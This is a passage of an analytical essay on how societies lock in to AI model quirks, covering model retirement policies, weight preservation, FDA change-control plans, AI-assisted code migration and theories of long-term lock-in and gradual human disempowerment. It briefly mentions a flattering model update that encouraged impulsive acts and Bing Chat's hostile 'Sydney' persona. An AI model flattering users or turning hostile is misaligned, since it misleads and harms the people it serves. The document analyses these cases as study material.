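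A small trial is also a poor test of how the surroundings will adapt. Ten robotaxis in a large city might never meet a driver who has learned to cut them off. The company would see the effects only after putting hundreds of cars on the road, when the habit might already be common. It could learn more by concentrating the ten cars in one neighborhood, where the same drivers would meet them every day.

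Limiting access to a model also slows the growth of dependence on it. According to endoflife.date, a website that tracks software support, Anthropic offers its model Claude Mythos 5 only to approved customers. Whatever the reason for the limit, fewer people can build on that model's quirks, but everyone else has to wait for an improvement they might want. Retraining in response to each trial also changes what people have to adapt to, which is another reason to prefer methods that need few deployments.

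### Old and new versions side by side

Customers can move at a convenient time if the developer keeps the old version running beside the new one. Kim's evidence suggests that longer notice reduces late migrations, though the effect is smaller than it appears in the raw figures. But people can also keep adapting to the old version during the overlap.

In the cost example, redoing six months of adaptation after an abrupt change would take 120 units. Suppose a six-month overlap halves this to 60 because people can plan the move. If newcomers can still choose the old version and adapt to it at the same rate as before, the number of adaptations will double by the end of the overlap. Redoing them at half the cost each will then take 120 units, so the overlap will have saved nothing, and the quirk itself will have cost another 60.

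Closing the old version to new users, as Replika did, avoids most of this. Re-adaptation then costs 60, and the quirk costs up to 60 more, depending on how early people leave.

A developer also has to pay for the overlap. Anthropic explains its retirements partly by the expense of keeping models available, which it says grows roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 60 days' notice, down from at least six months, with a qualification in a footnote, in an earlier version of the policy, *Model Deprecations*. The earlier version also guaranteed at launch that each model would stay available until a specific date at least a year away. With such a date, customers know how long their work will last before they begin it, instead of only learning later when they will have to redo it.

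A firm shutdown date limits how long dependence can grow, but the warning has to reach the people affected. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told users of the automation service, some of whom had probably never written a program, that any step relying on Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 would fail after that day.

Thomson and Pauly describe a firm cutoff in the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Some of its servers couldn't handle an extension, so other software retried without it. On a "flag day" in 2019, major operators removed this workaround together. This restored the extension for everyone, but coordinating the change took enormous effort, and most users lost access to sites that depended on the few servers that still couldn't handle the extension.

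### Keeping retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised the promise for going further than other AI labs had, but also wanted some form of continued access.

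Preserving weights fits Collingridge's advice because it makes a retirement reversible. If a successor proved dangerous, the company could bring the old model back. Researchers with access could also use old models to trace when a quirk first appeared. Anthropic hopes to make past models available again but hasn't promised to, so a customer whose program fails on the shutdown date can't count on it. Storing a model costs little compared with keeping it in service, but some customers might put off migrating in the hope that the old model will return.

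### Compatibility layers and customers' own tests

A compatibility layer makes a new system look like the old one to anything that depends on it. The disguise in TLS 1.3 worked in trials, but it left the protocol with fields that do nothing, and people can build new equipment that depends on them. The retries that browsers used before 2015 were also a compatibility measure, and attackers could exploit them.

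When a language model is replaced, a small program could convert the new model's answers to the old format. Imitating the old model's judgment would be much harder, and might amount to keeping the old model in service. Training the new model to avoid errors the old model didn't make spares users some relearning, but risks preserving old errors.

Customers can prepare for model changes by keeping their own tests of the behavior they need. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, advise companies to treat prompts as specifications and repeat the tests after each change. Since a model can answer the same question differently each time, one successful run proves little. A model that fails a test 5 percent of the time will usually pass a single run, but it will pass twenty in a row only 36 percent of the time.

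Badagi and colleagues work for a software consultancy and offer this as professional advice rather than a measured result. Tursio's experience supports it, since the company's tests caught several failures when it changed models. But customers can't test for behavior they don't know they rely on, and building good tests takes time that a small business may not have.

Tests can also add to dependence if they are too strict. Google's Java engineers found tests that required items to appear in a certain order when any order would have been correct. A customer with similar tests for a chatbot might reject a harmless correction because the answer no longer matched word for word. A better test would check only what the customer needs, such as whether the answer contains the right date.

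### Making the developer bear the cost

In the cost example, each month of delay costs 30 units, and the developer bears at most 10. A regulator could make up the difference by charging the developer 20 for every month that a known quirk remains. The developer would then have good reason to fix known quirks quickly, but less reason to look for others, unless the charge also covered quirks it should have found.

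Making the developer compensate people when it fixes a quirk could discourage it from making the fix. By month 12, the developer would owe 240 in compensation and spend 50 on the fix, for a benefit of 240, so it would save money by leaving the quirk alone. A charge for delay doesn't have this effect, but it could push a developer into a late fix that costs everyone else more than it gains.

In the United States, makers of medical devices that use AI can get some corrections authorized in advance. They often need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a device significantly. A law passed in December 2022 lets them submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their application for the device. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance for AI software, the plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and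 risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

This makes later corrections easier but takes the maker more work at the start. It also helps only with changes that somebody foresaw, and quirks are usually surprises, though a broad enough plan to retrain on new data could cover some of them. In the example of the doctor and the elderly patients, a plan that required only higher overall accuracy would have allowed the harmful update. A plan that set a minimum accuracy for each age group, or limited new errors, could have prevented it. There is little evidence yet on whether such plans get errors corrected sooner.

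The developer of a general chatbot needs no such permission in the United States. It can remove a quirk the day it finds one, and can introduce one just as quickly. Requiring approval for every change would slow both. A closer equivalent of the FDA's plan would be for the developer to commit publicly, at launch, to tests that each update must pass and a procedure for warning users.

### When to correct a quirk at once

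The case for gradual correction depends on how much harm the quirk does in the meantime. In the overlap example, six months of notice avoided 60 units of re-adaptation, but the quirk did up to 10 units of harm a month, so the two roughly cancel out. If the quirk did 100 units of harm a month, one month of overlap would do more harm than the notice avoided.

Delaying a correction may also harm people who gain nothing from the delay. Passengers might welcome six months' notice of a change to a robotaxi's routes, but waiting that long could put children crossing in front of a school bus at risk. OpenAI was right to withdraw its flattering update within days, even though some users had liked it, because the model was also encouraging people to act on impulse.

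An abrupt correction can itself be dangerous if people rely on the old behavior for their safety. A driver who expects a robotaxi to yield won't know that an update has changed its behavior. The company could update a few cars first or lower their speed at junctions for a while, unless the old behavior is the greater danger.

Sudden corrections are easiest when few people depend on the old behavior. After POODLE, browser makers removed SSLv3 immediately, and little broke because hardly anyone still needed it. Sullivan pointed out in 2017 that they couldn't have done the same with TLS 1.0, since dropping it would have locked out about 10 percent of users. An equally serious flaw in TLS 1.0 that year would have forced browser makers to choose between cutting those users off and leaving them exposed.

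## Could such lock-in shape the long-term future?

Excel's false leap day has lasted about forty years, far longer than language models have been in wide use. Some researchers think the early behavior of AI systems could affect society for much longer, perhaps permanently. Others expect AI to make old adaptations so easy to undo that few last.

### From one model's habit to a society's

Suppose most large employers screen job applications with the same model, which happens to favor people who describe their achievements in numbers. Applicants start to write that way, career advisers teach it, and companies count more things so their staff have numbers to report. Developers then train the next model on the applications of people who were hired and test whether it picks similar people, so the preference looks like good judgment even though nobody chose it.

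A quirk could shape the long-term future this way only if many systems share it, institutions settle around it, and later systems inherit it. Researchers have observed each of these steps, but with a different quirk each time. Models from four companies invented the same package names, a committee renamed human genes to avoid errors in Excel, and one model picked up another's preference for owls by training on number sequences the other had generated. Nobody has traced a single quirk through all three steps, and the idea that its effects would then last for generations is conjecture.

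Trivedi and colleagues give a theoretical reason why such lock-in could shape the long-term future. Many social situations have several equilibria, which are patterns of behavior that sustain themselves once established, and some are much better than others. Releasing a capable AI system changes what people can do and which behaviors benefit them, so it can push society into one equilibrium instead of another. In the hiring example, if the first model hadn't favored applications with numbers, few applicants would have included them, and nothing would have led the next model to favor them. The timing and scale of a release could therefore have effects that a later patch doesn't reverse.

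The paper is a position paper and doesn't test this claim, and two of its premises count against lock-in. First, people's responses to a system can make the patterns it relies on obsolete. Once every applicant uses numbers, the numbers no longer distinguish anyone, and employers have a reason to want a different model. Second, developers can change a model in days, while skills, laws and customs take weeks to years to change. Institutions may struggle to keep up, but a law that takes two years to pass can't develop around a quirk that developers remove in two months.

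### What would make an effect last

Historical events usually lose their influence as later events pile up. According to the philosopher William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), an event escapes this only if it could easily have gone differently, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's future, and it predictably makes that future better or worse. An AI quirk could easily meet the first condition, but no known quirk has lasted even a human lifetime, and few would have a predictable effect on the distant future.

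MacAskill thinks permanent lock-in may become possible because the usual causes of change could disappear. Rulers die, they can't fix their successors' values, and inventions and rivals upset their plans. Advanced AI might let people live much longer and choose the values of new minds, and it might concentrate power in one country. MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the variance in how good the future will be. That figure is a personal judgment rather than a calculation from data.

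A government whose power is secure only briefly could also extend it. If it is sure of ten years, it might use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty. If each term has a 90 percent chance of succeeding, the government has a 48 percent chance of surviving seven terms that double in length, which cover 1,270 years. With ten-year terms, it would need 127 of them to last as long, and its chance would be less than two in a million. But a quirk that nobody wants would not last this way, because somebody has to keep working to extend each term.

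*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how rulers could entrench their values on purpose. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can.) In Forethought's summary, a dominant power could train an AI system to enforce a constitution and give it authority over police and military robots. The power could store copies of the system in several places and reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. This differs from the lock-in of behavioral quirks because the people in charge want the result and build systems to preserve it.

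Such a plan could still preserve an accidental quirk. If the original system misread one clause of the constitution, later versions that shared the mistake would match it and pass the check against drift.

### Opinions that return as evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a feedback loop that needs no such plan. People tell a language model what they think, developers train the model on what people say, and people then take its answers as independent confirmation. The paper suggests that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift.

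In their mathematical model, one language model and *N* − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements and also hears the language model's estimate, which draws on everyone's. The language model gives each user's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the language model's a weight of λ₂. The group is certain to miss the truth if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

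With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the left side is 1.21. The language model takes in an early measurement error and passes it to all the users, who treat it as new evidence and return it to the model with more confidence. This recycled confidence grows by about 10 percent a round (the square root of 1.21 is 1.1). New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so the earliest errors eventually outweigh them. With both weights at 0.09, the recycled confidence shrinks by 10 percent a round and the group finds the right answer.

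If the language model divides its attention evenly among its users, having millions of them doesn't make the threshold easier to cross, because λ₁ is then 1/(*N* − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. Users would have to trust the model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust in each person shrinks as a group grows. They also list fact-checking and abilities that models acquire independently of people as forces against lock-in, but leave open how strong these are.

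They next ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum. The same model also played an authority that had read all their opinions, and the simulated people consulted it each round. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of views. This is weak evidence about real people, since one model played every part, the simulated people were told how much to trust the authority, and the simulation introduced no new facts.

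The real-world evidence comes from 167,062 people who used OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on the 2.5 percent of messages most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. In a separate analysis of the most active users, the estimated effect of these switches was negative on all six measures but statistically clear on only two.

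The bends are the most persuasive finding, because most other influences on what people write about change gradually. But a new version also behaves differently for reasons unrelated to its users' opinions, so the bends don't show that training on those opinions caused them. The study also measured what people wrote about rather than what they believed, and two users who take opposite sides on abortion raise much the same concepts. It therefore gives some evidence that the range of subjects narrowed, but none that anyone became stuck with a false belief. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomized experiments.

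### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that could arise even if every AI system did what its owner asked. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. Pay for labor makes up about 60 percent of the American economy, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did this work better and for less money, employers and governments would have strong reasons to use them, and people would lose leverage as well as jobs.

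The closest precedent is the rentier state, whose government gets most of its money from sources such as oil revenue. Because it depends less on taxing its citizens, it can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. Paying citizens a share of those taxes would protect their incomes, but it would also leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed their taxes. AI companies could meanwhile spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, and all of this could happen without a plot by rulers or AI systems.

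Society's reliance on AI labor persists here, rather than a quirk of any one model. That reliance gets harder to correct because the people who would demand a correction lose the power to force one. The figures on labor and spending are measurements, and rentier states are a real if imperfect comparison, but the step from there to a permanent loss of human influence is conjecture. Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe labor's share of the economy as remarkably stable for over a century.

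They also give an example closer to an ordinary quirk. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes turned emotional and hostile and called itself Sydney. Users and journalists published the conversations, which became training data for later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 could slip into similar behavior after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and developers now usually adjust their public models to prevent such behavior. A persona can therefore outlast its product and still be suppressible.

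Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. People in these accounts hardly organize or fight back, although English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have recently gone on strike over AI. Europe, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment could even provoke people to prevent it. Jedlička wants such accounts to specify the social mechanisms that could stop or redirect each step.

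This objection casts more doubt on a smooth transition than on the possibility of reaching the same outcome. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but expect that AI surveillance and policing could suppress it. Some of Jedlička's own mechanisms also promote lock-in. Early choices about training data and rules may leave "foundational imprints" on later models, and people attached to AI systems may campaign to keep them, as GPT-4o's users did. Jedlička doesn't estimate which mechanisms would prevail.

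### Can AI undo what people built around it?

One argument against long-term lock-in is that models are replaced quickly. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, which is little time for a society to adapt to it. Competing models also have different quirks, although they share some errors. And AI agents can now rewrite much of the code that used to make change expensive.

One example is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. According to Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 agents moved 535,496 lines of its code to Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, reports that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that an early version of Claude Fable 5 did much of the work. Sumner thought that without AI, the rewrite would have taken three engineers about a year, so the team would never have done it.

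Anthropic (2026) reports that the computing cost about $165,000, and that migrating a million lines of code used to cost $3 million to $4 million over four years. The team fixed all nineteen faults that turned up after the agents' work was merged into the main code. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding tool had been running on the new version for nearly a month and hardly anyone had noticed.

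Bun was an unusually good candidate because it had an engineer who knew the code thoroughly and a large set of tests that worked on both the old version and the new. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) tested a more typical case, a business system for shopping malls that had been in use for over twenty years. An agent got one attempt at each of twelve features, with no human help. The new code matched 92 percent of the old behavior for simple features but only 47 percent for the two most complex ones. The computing cost an average of $1.66 for a simple feature and $10.28 for a complex one, excluding the work of finding and repairing what the agent missed.

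Agents also have mixed success when a change elsewhere breaks a program. In *Update from Hell* (2026), the best agent completed about half of the difficult software updates it was given. *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026) had agents write rules that repair such programs automatically. Between 0 and 79 percent of the well-formed rules worked, depending on the model and the tool. *SDAD* (2026) reports that three developers at Google used a language model in 39 migrations over twelve months and thought it had halved the time. Alves and colleagues used an older model than Sumner did, and newer models will probably do better.

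However, these projects measure how well agents can change code while preserving its behavior. Anthropic's guide to migrations treats the original program as the correct answer, and one of the company's engineers counted any change in behavior as a bug. Agents following this method could rewrite all of Excel in a new language, and it would still include February 29, 1900. Agents could also make it much cheaper to repair the worksheets that depend on that day, but the worksheets' owners would still have to agree on when to switch.

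In the opening example, re-adaptation took 20 units for each month since launch, and a fix stopped being worthwhile after month 9.5. Suppose half of those 20 units are for rewriting code, and AI cuts that half by 90 percent. The monthly total falls to 11, and the deadline for a worthwhile fix moves to about month 17. Even if rewriting code took no effort, the deadline would move only to month 19, because the other 10 units would remain. If easier coding led people to write ten times as much code around the quirk, the deadline would return to month 9.5.

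### Roads, laws, skills and attachment

The benefit of AI labor therefore depends on what people have adapted. No study has compared the kinds of adaptation, so the table gives a rough judgment for each.

| What has adapted | What AI agents can do | What a change still needs |
|---|---|---|
| One organization's code | Rewrite and test it | Someone who knows what it should do |
| Documents and procedures | Revise the copies they can reach | Staff who follow the new version |
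| Shared file formats | Convert files and write converters | Agreement on when to switch |
| Roads and equipment | Plan the work | Materials, construction and permission |
| Laws | Draft an amendment | Votes and public acceptance |
| Skills | Explain and set exercises | The learner's own practice |
| Attachment to a model | Imitate the old model | Users who accept the substitute |

An agent could draft the repeal of a traffic rule in minutes, but a legislature would still have to debate and pass it. Trivedi and colleagues argue that people must be able to contest such decisions, and that they may resist or withdraw from arrangements they no longer see as legitimate. Faster drafting therefore saves only part of the time. But the delay also makes legislators less likely to write a passing quirk into law.

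Roads might become cheaper to change if robots could do the construction, though the land and materials would still cost money. Skills and attachment are different because people have to do the adjusting themselves. A doctor has to practice to regain a lost skill, however good the teaching is. But an adaptation that is hard for one person to undo can still fade across a population. Most ChatGPT users had stopped using GPT-4o within months, and new doctors can train without learning an old model's errors.

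Cheap AI labor could also change who can ask for a correction. A city might use agents to revise all its procedures in a week instead of the year its staff would have needed. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, replacing the staff would remove people whose objections could have forced the revision. They propose watching for this by tracking AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.
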